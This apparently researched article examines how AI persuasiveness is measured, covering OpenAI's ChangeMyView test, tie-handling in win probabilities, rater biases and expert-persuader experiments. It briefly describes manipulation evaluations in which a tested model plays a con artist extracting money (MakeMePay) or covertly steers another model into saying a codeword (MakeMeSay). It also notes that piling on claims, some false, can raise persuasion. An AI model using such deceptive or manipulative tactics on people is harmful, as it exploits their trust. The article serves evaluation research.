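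Jo and colleagues exclude comments whose text Reddit has replaced with "[deleted]", since there is nothing left to analyse. If people tend to delete replies that went badly, the unsuccessful replies that remain are better than unsuccessful replies typically are. A deleted comment may also have partly persuaded the poster, in which case a surviving reply gets credit for the effect of both.

The size of this bias is unknown. Tan and colleagues don't report how many discussions they lost when posters deleted their accounts. Copying discussions soon after people post them would save more of the text, but would not help with the 2013–2015 discussions that most studies still use.

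### Why researchers still use deltas

The main argument for the delta is that it comes from the person whose mind changed. That person held the view before any researcher was involved, cared enough to write out the reasons, and earned no money by agreeing. In a typical laboratory study, the experimenter chooses the topic, and a participant who has barely thought about it moves a slider after reading a paragraph. The slider measures small changes much better than a delta does, but the participant may have formed the opinion only five minutes earlier.

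Tan and colleagues also value that posters mark individual arguments. A before-and-after survey of a whole discussion could show that someone's view had changed, but not which of 54 replies changed it. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of how storytelling affects persuasion, uses the same 2013–2015 discussions for similar reasons, including posters' explicit signals.

A delta is much stronger evidence that a reply persuaded the poster than a missing delta is that the reply failed. When a poster gives a delta and explains why, the reply probably helped change their mind. When a poster says nothing, they may have rejected the argument, missed it, or already accepted it from someone else. A collection of successful human arguments can therefore be fairly reliable even if the unsuccessful ones are poorly labeled. But an AI judge that has to tell successful arguments from unsuccessful ones needs both labels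 to be right.

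## How OpenAI compared its models with ChangeMyView users

In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, new raters score every reply, so the test doesn't rely on missing deltas, and it doesn't matter whether the original poster read the reply. But the result depends on the raters, the human replies OpenAI picked, and a calculation that is easy to misread.

### What the raters did

A system card is the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. Two of them describe the test in the same words: OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers the models o1-preview and o1-mini, and OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* of January 2025. The procedure has five steps:

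1. OpenAI collects posts from ChangeMyView, such as the one about shoes.
2. It collects "existing persuasive human responses" as the human baseline.
3. It prompts a model to write replies that try to persuade the original poster.
4. Raters read a post with either a human reply or an AI reply, and grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 using a rubric.
5. OpenAI gathers 3,000 of these ratings and compares the scores of the human and AI replies.

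Neither card includes the rubric, the prompt, the number of posts or the number of raters per reply. The rubric matters most, because a language model would do better under one that rewards clear structure than under one that rewards a surprising point. It is also unclear how OpenAI got the posts, although TechCrunch's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* (2025) reports the company's claim that the test was unrelated to its Reddit licensing deal.

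The second step is ambiguous because "persuasive" responses could mean replies that earned a delta or any replies people wrote to persuade. Since deltas are rare, beating most delta-winning replies would be much harder than beating most ordinary ones. Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* takes the baseline to be "random humans". If OpenAI used only replies with deltas, that headline understates how persuasive the models are.

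Each rater grades one reply at a time rather than choosing between the AI's reply and a person's. This lets OpenAI collect ratings of the human replies once and compare them with the ratings of each new model's replies. The drawback is that a strict rater may give a 3 to a reply that a generous rater would give a 4, and the comparison treats those scores as different.

### From ratings to a win probability

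OpenAI's score is the win probability, which compares random pairs of AI and human replies. With only five possible ratings, many pairs will tie. The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

A = P(AI > human) + ½P(tie)

Here A is the win probability, P(AI > human) is the share of all possible AI–human pairs in which the AI reply is rated higher, and P(tie) is the share with equal ratings. If A is 50%, neither side tends to get higher ratings.

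These invented ratings show how much the ties can matter:

| Rating | Human replies | AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% |
| 3 | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |

An AI reply with a 4 beats every human reply with a 1, 2 or 3, which is 70% of them. Since 40% of the AI replies have a 4, they contribute 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 to the chance of a win. Adding up the contributions from AI replies with ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives

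P(AI > human) = 0.008 + 0.105 + 0.280 + 0.180 = 0.573

For a tie, both replies need the same rating, so we multiply the two percentages in each row and add the results:

P(tie) = 0.002 + 0.020 + 0.105 + 0.080 + 0.020 = 0.227

The human reply wins the remaining 20% of pairs. An evaluator could turn these numbers into three quite different scores:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
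| Count only outright wins | 0.573 | 57% |
| Count each tie as half a win | 0.573 + 0.227 ÷ 2 | 69% |
| Leave ties out | 0.573 ÷ (1 − 0.227) | 74% |

The cards don't explain which of these OpenAI used. Taken literally, "rated as more persuasive" counts only outright wins, so two equally persuasive sets of replies would each score below 50% because of ties. If we compared the human replies in the example with another set that had the same ratings, each set would win outright only 38% of the time.

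Splitting ties has the advantage of matching a standard statistic, the Mann–Whitney U. To find U, we compare every AI rating with every human rating and count one point for each AI win and half a point for each tie. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the win probability:

A = U ÷ (number of AI ratings × number of human ratings)

With 1,500 ratings on each side, there are 2.25 million pairs, and U in the example is about 1.54 million. The Mann–Whitney test then checks whether U is further from half the number of pairs than chance would explain.

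U depends only on which rating is higher. This suits a 1-to-5 scale, because nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5, but it hides how large the differences are. If every human reply got a 1 and every AI reply got a 2, the AI would score 100% even though the raters thought all the replies were weak. Average ratings would show this. In the earlier example, they are 2.95 for people and 3.68 for the AI.

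The treatment of ties also affects whether a model can score above 95%, the level OpenAI regards as clearly superhuman. In the example, 10% of human replies have the top rating of 5. A model that got a 5 for every reply would score 90% if the evaluator counted only outright wins, exactly 95% if ties were split, and 100% if ties were left out. It could therefore pass the threshold only if ties were left out.

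### Why the score is not a percentile of people

OpenAI calls the result a "persuasiveness percentile" and suggests that readers can roughly interpret it as the models' rank among humans. On that reading, a score of 82% would mean that a model is more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users. But the test compares single ratings of single replies. The same person can write both good and bad replies, and two raters may disagree about the same reply.

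A numerical example shows how far apart the two can be. Say that challengers' average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Individual ratings vary around each person's own average with a standard deviation of 0.9, and a model's ratings vary by the same amount. The model's average is 0.8 points above the typical challenger's. That is two standard deviations, so the model would rank above about 98% of the people. Its lead in a single comparison is much less secure, because both replies' ratings vary:

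0.8 ÷ √(0.4² + 0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.60

On a bell curve, a lead of 0.60 standard deviations corresponds to a win probability of about 73%, so a model at the 98th percentile of authors would win only about that often.

Linch compares OpenAI's 78% for GPT-4o with the Zurich researchers' live experiment on the forum, where GPT-4o reached the 98th percentile of users. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests fail to bring out all of a model's ability. That may be right, but a gap of this size could also appear without any difference in ability if one number ranks users and the other compares single replies. The live experiment also counted changed minds instead of ratings.

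The baseline probably also over-represents frequent users, unless OpenAI limited the number of replies per author. Someone who comments every day contributes far more replies to the forum than someone who comments once a year, so a random reply is more likely to come from the daily commenter.

### How much 3,000 ratings can settle

If the 3,000 ratings were independent and split evenly between AI and human replies, the score in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. That would be small enough to tell most of OpenAI's models apart.

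But ratings of the same reply aren't independent. If the human reply to the shoe post happens to be a dull one, fifteen raters will probably all give it low marks, and together they have mostly learned about that one reply. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per reply and ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same reply. If OpenAI had used 100 posts, with one human reply and one AI reply to each and fifteen ratings per reply, that would make 3,000 ratings. A modest correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 1,500 ratings of AI replies would then be worth only about 395 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about 3.5 points. Hiring more raters would barely help, since with 100 replies and this correlation, even a million ratings would be worth less than 500 independent ones.

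Using the same posts repeatedly causes a similar problem. A model might have an excellent answer to the shoe post but nothing useful to say about speed limits, so its score depends on which posts OpenAI happened to choose. More ratings of the same posts can't fix that. A post that is difficult for both people and models matters less, because it can lower both their scores and the effect then partly cancels out. Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty from the choice of posts by repeatedly drawing random samples of posts, each with all its ratings, and measuring how much the score changes.

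OpenAI (2025) acknowledges a similar problem in its GPT-4.5 system card. The confidence intervals in the card can be too narrow because they reflect how much a model's results vary when it attempts the same problems again, but not all of the variation between problems. OpenAI was describing other tests, but the same reasoning applies to forum posts.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings per model or 3,000 in total. The September 2024 chart has six model versions. If the 3,000 ratings were split equally among these and the human replies, each would have about 430, and the margin would be around 3.4 points even before any correction for repeated ratings.

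### The scores, and where the early ones come from

The newest model OpenAI is known to have tested this way came out in February 2025, so the scores are out of date. But people still quote the early scores, and the published figures are inconsistent.

| Model | September 2024 card | Later figure | Source of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 38 | Ars Technica |
| o1-mini | 68.4% and 69.5% | 77 | Ars Technica |
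| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 80–90 | OpenAI |
| o1-preview | 75.7% and 81.8% | none | |
| o1 | not yet released | high 80s | Ars Technica |
| o3-mini | not yet released | 80–90 | OpenAI |

Where the September card gives two figures, the first is for the model before OpenAI added its safety measures and the second is for the model after.

In its September 2024 card, OpenAI put GPT-3.5, the 2022 model, level with people and o1-mini just below 70%. The best-known figures, which Ars Technica reported after the release of the full o1, put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile, clearly less persuasive than people, and o1-mini at the 77th. Those figures probably come from a later chart, for which OpenAI had recalculated the scores or run the test again.

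A new way of treating ties can't by itself explain why the scores changed. Counting only outright wins, instead of splitting ties, could easily have lowered GPT-3.5's score from 50% to 38%, but it would also have lowered o1-mini's score, which rose. Leaving ties out would have raised o1-mini's score but kept GPT-3.5 at about 50%. OpenAI must have changed something else, perhaps the human replies, the raters or the prompt, so a trend line through scores from different cards would be misleading. GPT-4o's rise from 78% into the 80–90 range may be partly due to the same changes, or to updates to GPT-4o itself.

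Comparisons within one system card are safer than comparisons across cards. In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 28 points higher than GPT-3.5. The o1 models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering. This made them much better at mathematics and programming, but the smaller one scored below GPT-4o and the larger one was within four points of it. In January 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored in the same ten-point range. Either reasoning doesn't help much with writing a single persuasive reply, or the raters were already giving such high marks that the scale left little room for improvement.

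The six-point difference between the two versions of o1-preview is harder to interpret. The version with safety measures did better, even though such measures can lower a model's score by making it refuse a task. The extra training may have improved the model's writing, or the difference may be mostly noise.

OpenAI compared the result with a second test, in which raters saw two short political messages by different models and chose the more persuasive one. The safety-trained o1-preview came first in both tests, followed by GPT-4o and then the other version of o1-preview. OpenAI took the "strikingly similar" order as a sign that the tests were robust. The similarity suggests that the rankings don't depend on one particular set of posts. But both tests measure perceived persuasiveness, so even identical rankings might not show which model is best at changing people's minds.

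OpenAI rated all of these reasoning models "medium" for persuasion. In its summary for o3-mini, OpenAI describes the model's arguments as "similarly persuasive to human-written text" and says the model does not outperform top human writers. The first description fits poorly with the test results, in which the model's replies score above human ones 80–90% of the time. The ChangeMyView test is also weak evidence for the second claim, because it doesn't separate top writers from the rest of the human baseline.

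### The end of the test

The last card known to report the test is OpenAI's *deep research system card*, dated 25 February 2025. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, also scored between 80% and 90%. OpenAI thought it would be a poor choice for a mass persuasion campaign because it was slow, wordy and expensive to run. Rating its arguments can't measure these limits.

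In the same card, OpenAI said it was rethinking how it tests persuasion to account for how people tailor messages to their targets, distribute them widely and repeat them over time. The influence operations it had found on its own platform often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and a single reply to a stranger's post involves little of either.

Two days later, OpenAI published the GPT-4.5 card without the ChangeMyView test. Two games between AI models remained:

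- In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been given an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars.
- In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to use a secret codeword without realising what the game is. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72% of the time.

OpenAI still rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, this time without using human ratings. These games are cheap to run and, unlike the ChangeMyView test, measure what the target does. But the target is another language model, and a trick that works on GPT-4o may not work on a person. The results also depend on what the evaluator counts as success. For example, deep research extracted 21% of the available money, more than GPT-4.5 did, but GPT-4.5 got paid more often.

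OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* was the first under the new rules, and its framework assessment covers only the three areas that OpenAI still tracks. The capability assessment in the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers the same three areas.

The ChangeMyView test doesn't seem to have a direct successor at OpenAI, though some newer tests cover related risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes long conversations with simulated users that test how the model handles mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. These conversations include the repeated contact that the forum test lacked. But the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so it measures how the model behaves towards vulnerable people, not how persuasive it could be if asked.

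OpenAI also looks for people who misuse its models to influence others. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had banned a group of accounts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. The people behind it had hidden their Russian origins, published copied academic work under false names and created an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. They seem to have reached only small audiences. Investigations like this show what people try to do with a model and how far their messages spread, but they happen after release, and OpenAI can't use them to predict whether its next model will write more convincing arguments.

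## What can bias a comparison between AI and archived human replies

Raters can score an AI reply higher than a ChangeMyView user's reply even if the AI reply is no better at changing minds. This is partly because of who the raters are, and partly because the forum users wrote for one particular person, often years ago, and never expected anyone to grade their replies against an AI's.

### Raters who never held the view

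Raters stand in for an original poster who is no longer available, but they may not share the poster's view. If the poster defends a shoes-off rule, a rater who has always kept their shoes on indoors may give full marks to a reply against the rule because it says what they already believe. The poster, who knows the usual objections and still wants clean floors, might find the same reply unconvincing.

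*I understand your perspective* tested for this bias. Raters saw 100 posts, each with one reply that had earned a delta and another by GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, and judged which was more likely to change the poster's view. Three people rated each pair, and the majority chose the AI's reply in 83% of cases. The paper acknowledges that raters "can only speculate" about somebody else's mind, so they were also asked whether they themselves agreed with each reply. In 42 cases the raters agreed with only one of the two replies, and in 37 of those they picked that reply as the more persuasive.

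Most raters agreed with 92 of the AI's replies but only 66 of the human ones, which helped the AI. Courtesy may be one reason, since nearly all the AI's replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the study's title, which was much rarer in replies that had earned a delta. But agreement can't explain the whole result, because raters also tended to prefer the AI's reply in the 58 cases where most of them didn't agree with it. They may also have agreed with some replies because those replies had persuaded them.

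Evaluators can reduce this bias by asking people for their opinion first and giving each post only to raters who share the poster's view. Such raters are harder to find when the opinion is unusual. They may also be less committed to the view than the poster, because someone who ticks "agree" on a form may never have thought about the question long enough to write 500 characters about it.

### High marks and changed minds

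Even a rater who shares the poster's view is only judging how persuasive a reply seems. There is some evidence that such judgments are related to actual persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error.

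But we can't tell from a correlation across people which message works better. Suppose six people who favour the shoes-off rule each read one reply. We record how each person rates their reply and how many points they move against the rule.

| Type of reader | AI reply: rating | AI reply: attitude change | Human reply: rating | Human reply: attitude change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
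| Average | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Easy-going | 5 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| **Mean** | **4** | **5** | **3** | **7** |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and attitude change is 0.66, because easy-going readers give higher ratings and also change their attitudes more. Yet the AI's reply gets higher ratings than the human's and changes attitudes less.

Hiring experts as raters may not help. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which people who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups did no better than the public at predicting which of 172 campaign messages would sway voters.

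Readers can rate AI writing much more highly than human writing even when it is only slightly more persuasive. In a large British study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a paragraph on a political question. An AI model then wrote another paragraph expressing the same opinion, which the person could edit. Readers who didn't know about the AI rated its paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. But when nearly 8,000 other readers gave their views before and after reading, the AI paragraphs moved them only 1.41 points further than the human ones.

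The scoring method can also change who wins a debate. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates about British government policy among 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups. Raters compared excerpts and chose who argued more persuasively, and the AI set-ups took the top nine places. The researchers also ranked the debaters on "logical persuasiveness", using formal rules under which a debater loses by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. On this ranking, students took first place and five of the top ten. The student who came first had ranked fifteenth with the raters, and the raters' favourite, a version of GPT-4o that could look up arguments in a database, came thirteenth.

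The design removes some of the AI's usual advantages by limiting each turn to five sentences and having raters compare only speakers who argued for the same political side. But the second ranking's name, "logical persuasiveness", overstates what it measures. Each AI judged whether it had itself conceded, so a model that conceded easily could lose a debate that a student with worse arguments would have drawn by refusing to concede. The debates also covered a single topic, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The results are a good reason not to rely on raters alone, but they don't show that the students would have changed more minds, because neither ranking measures that.

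The best remedy is to measure attitude change in people randomly assigned to read one reply or the other. If that costs too much for every reply, evaluators can do it for a sample of, say, 40 and check whether the highest-rated replies also change attitudes the most.

### Which human replies the AI has to beat

OpenAI calls the replies in its human baseline "persuasive", but in defining the score it refers only to "a randomly selected human response". Neither description makes clear whether all the replies had earned deltas.

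Either way, beating a random reply isn't the same as beating the best one. Posters on ChangeMyView usually get many replies, and only one has to be good. Suppose an AI reply is better than 85% of human replies. To beat the best of ten independently chosen ones, it has to beat all ten, and the chance of that is

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

or about 20%. A reply would need to be better than about 93% of human replies to beat the best of ten half the time. Even at 95%, OpenAI's superhuman threshold, it would lose to the best of ten about 40% of the time.

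The calculation applies to one reply of fixed quality. A model whose replies vary in quality can have the same average score and do much better against the best of ten. If half of its replies beat 99% of human ones and the other half beat 71%, it still beats a randomly chosen human reply 85% of the time, but it beats the best of ten about 47% of the time. So we can't work out from OpenAI's published score how its models would do against the best human reply to each post.

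Evaluators can check how much the result depends on the choice of human replies by reporting separate scores against random replies, delta-winning replies and the best reply to each post. They should use one group of raters to choose the best reply and another to score it, because the top-rated reply of ten probably got its high rating partly by luck, and new raters would tend to rate it lower.

However, a model can still score higher against stronger human replies. GPT-3.5-turbo beat delta-winning replies 83% of the time in *I understand your perspective*, whereas GPT-3.5 was level with people in OpenAI's September 2024 test. The studies used different prompts, posts and raters, and only the first had raters choose between two replies side by side. Those differences seem to have affected the scores more than the quality of the human replies did.

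### What the human writers were trying to do

ChangeMyView users write for free, and some probably care more about having an interesting argument than about winning it, but the model is explicitly told to persuade.

Many challengers also expect a conversation. Someone might open by asking what the poster does when a guest has a bad foot, planning to build on the answer. A rater who sees only the question will think it a weak reply. In *I understand your perspective*, the researchers labeled all of a successful challenger's comments before the delta as opinion-changing, so some of the human replies may have been one step in a longer argument, but they told the models to change the poster's view in a single reply. Evaluators can make the comparison fairer by using only exchanges in which the poster gave a delta for a single opening reply.

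Late challengers have another disadvantage. They may look for a different argument if somebody has already made the best one, while a model that sees only the post can use the best one every time. AI models also tend to choose the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI essays on 195 questions that the New York Times had put to invited writers. Within each debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of those from five AI models. A rater who reads only one AI reply can't notice this repetition, but a poster who read ten soon would. To reduce this bias, evaluators can use only early human replies, or show the model the earlier replies and ask it to add something new.

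The remedy for low effort is to pay people who are good at persuading. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) took their human messages from professional political consultants because online crowd workers can write poor ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, AI models and people tried to change participants' views on British policy issues. The table gives the attitude change in percentage points, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral.

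| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Best performers from a four-round tournament, with prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, with a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Choice of issues, and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
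| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won every comparison, but its lead over the coached debaters was only half its lead over random laypeople. A forum test might exaggerate an AI's lead if the archived replies are closer to the laypeople's work than to the coached debaters'. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, so a lack of effort or talent can't explain the AI's whole advantage in conversation. These experiments also avoid two other problems with forum tests, because participants reported their own views and both sides argued about current issues. The comparison may still have been unfair, because the researchers told the AI to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, which was to provide a lot of information, while the debaters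 saw those instructions only during coaching.

Older research was less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and found an average difference between AI and people of only 0.02 standard deviations. But it attributed about three quarters of the variation in results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Together, the model, the topic and whether participants could reply seemed to explain most of this variation, although an analysis of only 12 results can easily find patterns that aren't there.

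### Length and polish

Archived replies vary greatly in length. *PerSo* (2026) compared pairs of Reddit replies, one successful and one not. In a quarter of the pairs where the successful reply was longer, it was about five times as long or more. Because human replies differ this much, evaluators can't expect an AI's replies to match them in length by chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI is without its advantage in length and speed. In live chat, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

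The models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers set a new target each day:

new target = (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the average length of the debaters' replies, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the sample. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. If the AI's remaining replies average 45 words, its final average will be 51.

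The restricted AI still wrote more in total than the coached debaters, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and theirs 4.7. The experiment changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it provides. The AI's fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the restrictions, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, so a persuader may gain from adding claims even if some are false.

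The AI's advantage should be smaller in a forum test, because ChangeMyView users can take an hour over a reply and often write several hundred words. Writing speed also doesn't affect raters who see only the finished text. But a model may fit more claims into 300 words than someone typing on a phone, and raters who don't check those claims may rate its reply as more persuasive because of them.

Evaluators can match length by giving the model the word count of the competing human reply and discarding any attempt that misses it by more than, say, 10%. They can also remove headings and bullet points and correct spelling in both replies.

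Polish is harder to separate from content. Researchers could have an AI edit the human reply, then compare the original, the edited version and the AI's own reply. If the edited version did nearly as well as the AI's reply, most of the AI's lead would be due to polish. But the edit may change more than style. Röttger and colleagues asked models to rewrite or improve a person's paragraph without changing its length. Readers' impressions of the text and its author still shifted by about 5 or 6 points on average, roughly half as much as when the model had only the person's bullet points or a number showing how strongly they agreed.

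They also found that AI paragraphs persuaded readers no better than human ones where the AI had changed impressions little, but moved readers 2.87 points further where it had changed impressions a lot. The larger effect may partly reflect poor human writing, not just AI polish, because the AI changed impressions most where the human paragraph was weak.

### Facts that have aged

An AI replying to an old post can cite evidence that didn't exist when the human wrote, while the human reply may contain predictions that have since proved wrong. For example, a ChangeMyView user writing in 2014 might have argued about what would happen if the United States legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, which it did in 2015. A rater today knows what happened, and the AI probably does too. Old statistics and dead links can also make a good human argument look careless.

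Kim and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by dropping questions whose answers change quickly. They used two language models to estimate how soon the natural answer to each question would change, and removed the question if either estimate was within about a year. This filter would keep the shoe post but remove a post about an election campaign. Its drawback is that it removes many political arguments, which matter most for the feared harms. Evaluators could instead tell the model to use only facts known on the date of the post, although checking that it has followed this instruction takes work. Using recent posts largely avoids the problem, but then some of the "human" replies may be AI-written.

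### Guessing which text is AI-written

Evaluators can hide who wrote a reply, but raters may recognise an AI's style. Whether this helps or hurts the AI seems to depend on the task.

Knowing that an AI wrote a single message may have little effect on how much it changes attitudes. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about four policy proposals shifted people's attitudes by 9.74 points on average. Almost 95% of the participants who saw a label attributing the message to an AI or a person believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to the size of the shift. Labels may affect ratings of persuasiveness more. *I understand your perspective* summarises earlier work by Karinshak and colleagues, in which people often rated AI-written vaccination messages as more persuasive than human ones, but not when a label revealed that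 an AI had written them. If so, raters who recognise an AI's style could rate a message lower even though it would have persuaded them.

Believing that they are talking to an AI can make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

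Participants may have argued back less when they guessed they were talking to an AI, which might explain some of its lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, but 294 words in under a second is a strong hint. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made it seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, and participants may then have argued back more. The amount of information still looks like the better explanation, because it also predicted which groups of human persuaders did best.

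Evaluators can measure how much raters' beliefs about who wrote a reply affect their scores by randomly labeling the same reply as human-written for some raters and AI-written for others, then comparing the scores. This is a stronger test than asking raters at the end who they think wrote the reply and comparing scores by their answers, because a reply that sounds like AI may also be better or worse in other ways.

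### Paid reading and ordinary life

Raters read the whole reply, but people on a forum skip replies that look long or dull. Suppose an AI's reply moves its readers by 6 points, while a shorter human reply moves its readers by 4. If 30% of people read the AI's reply and 50% read the human's, the average effects are 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 points and 0.50 × 4 = 2.0 points. The human reply is slightly more persuasive in practice, although the AI's would win easily in a test that made everyone read both. Evaluators can measure this by letting participants choose what to read and including those who skipped the reply in the average.

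The expert-persuader experiments have this problem too. Participants earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation, conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues admit would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The persuaders were all strangers to them, whereas people often discuss politics with friends they already trust. The software also prevented people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept AI-written text out of the human messages but stopped the debaters from using prepared answers.

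The fourth experiment came closer to ordinary life by measuring donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage isn't limited to opinion scales, although people part more easily with a pound they have just been given than with a monthly payment.

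The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it. Ratings collected straight after reading can't show whether an argument's effect lasts, but evaluators who measure attitude change can check by asking the same people again months later.

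## Using recorded outcomes to test AI judges

Evaluators who compare AI replies with archived human ones need new raters, and the raters' preferences affect the score. They don't need raters if the AI only has to say which archived argument worked. They can instead check its answers against the outcome recorded at the time, such as a delta, a vote on a debate site or the measured result of an experiment.

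### What judging has to do with persuading

A model that can recognise a persuasive message could write ten drafts and send only the most persuasive one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training made models as much as 51% more persuasive, so models seem to have room to improve.

How much a model gains by choosing among its drafts depends on how closely its scores follow the drafts' real effects. If both follow bell curves, the average gain is

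gain = r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the scores and the real effects, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and m is how many standard deviations the best draft typically lies above the average one (1.54 for ten drafts, 2.51 for a hundred). Tests of AI judges often report a different number, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the right argument. If we call that share a, we can convert it with

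r = sin(π(a − ½))

where the angle is in radians.

Suppose the persuasive effects of a model's drafts have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale. A perfect judge choosing from ten drafts would gain an average of 3.1 points over a random pick. A judge that identifies the more persuasive draft in 57% of pairs has a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual effects, and would gain 0.7 points from ten drafts or 1.1 points from a hundred. These gains are small, but generating extra drafts takes almost no compute.

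The calculation probably overestimates how much the judge helps. Archived replies come from many people and differ in length, tone and argument, whereas one model's drafts tend to make the same points. A judge that scores well by preferring 400-word replies to 100-word ones won't help choose between ten drafts of 300 words. If the judge has preferences that people don't share, choosing from more drafts will also tend to select for those preferences.

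A model that scores badly as a judge may still be able to persuade people, even if it can't tell which of its messages worked. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted people's beliefs in short conversations. But when the researchers had language models play the person being persuaded, the simulated beliefs didn't change the way people's did.

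### Deltas as the answer key

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested eight models on their 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. Each model saw a post and one reply at a time. It had to play the original poster and decide whether the reply had changed its view, counting a substantial adjustment as a change. The researchers compared the answers with the deltas using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what guessing would produce:

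κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Half of these replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% whatever share of a model's answers are yes. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.5, gave answers that matched the deltas 58.9% of the time, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.079, or about 54% agreement.

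Models with similar scores made very different mistakes. The study's error rates imply that three of them said yes this often:

| Model | Replies with a delta | Replies without a delta | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 13 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 11 points |

Gemini was easy to persuade and GLM was stubborn, but neither was much likelier to say yes to a reply that had really worked. (When half the replies have a delta, the difference in the last column equals kappa.)

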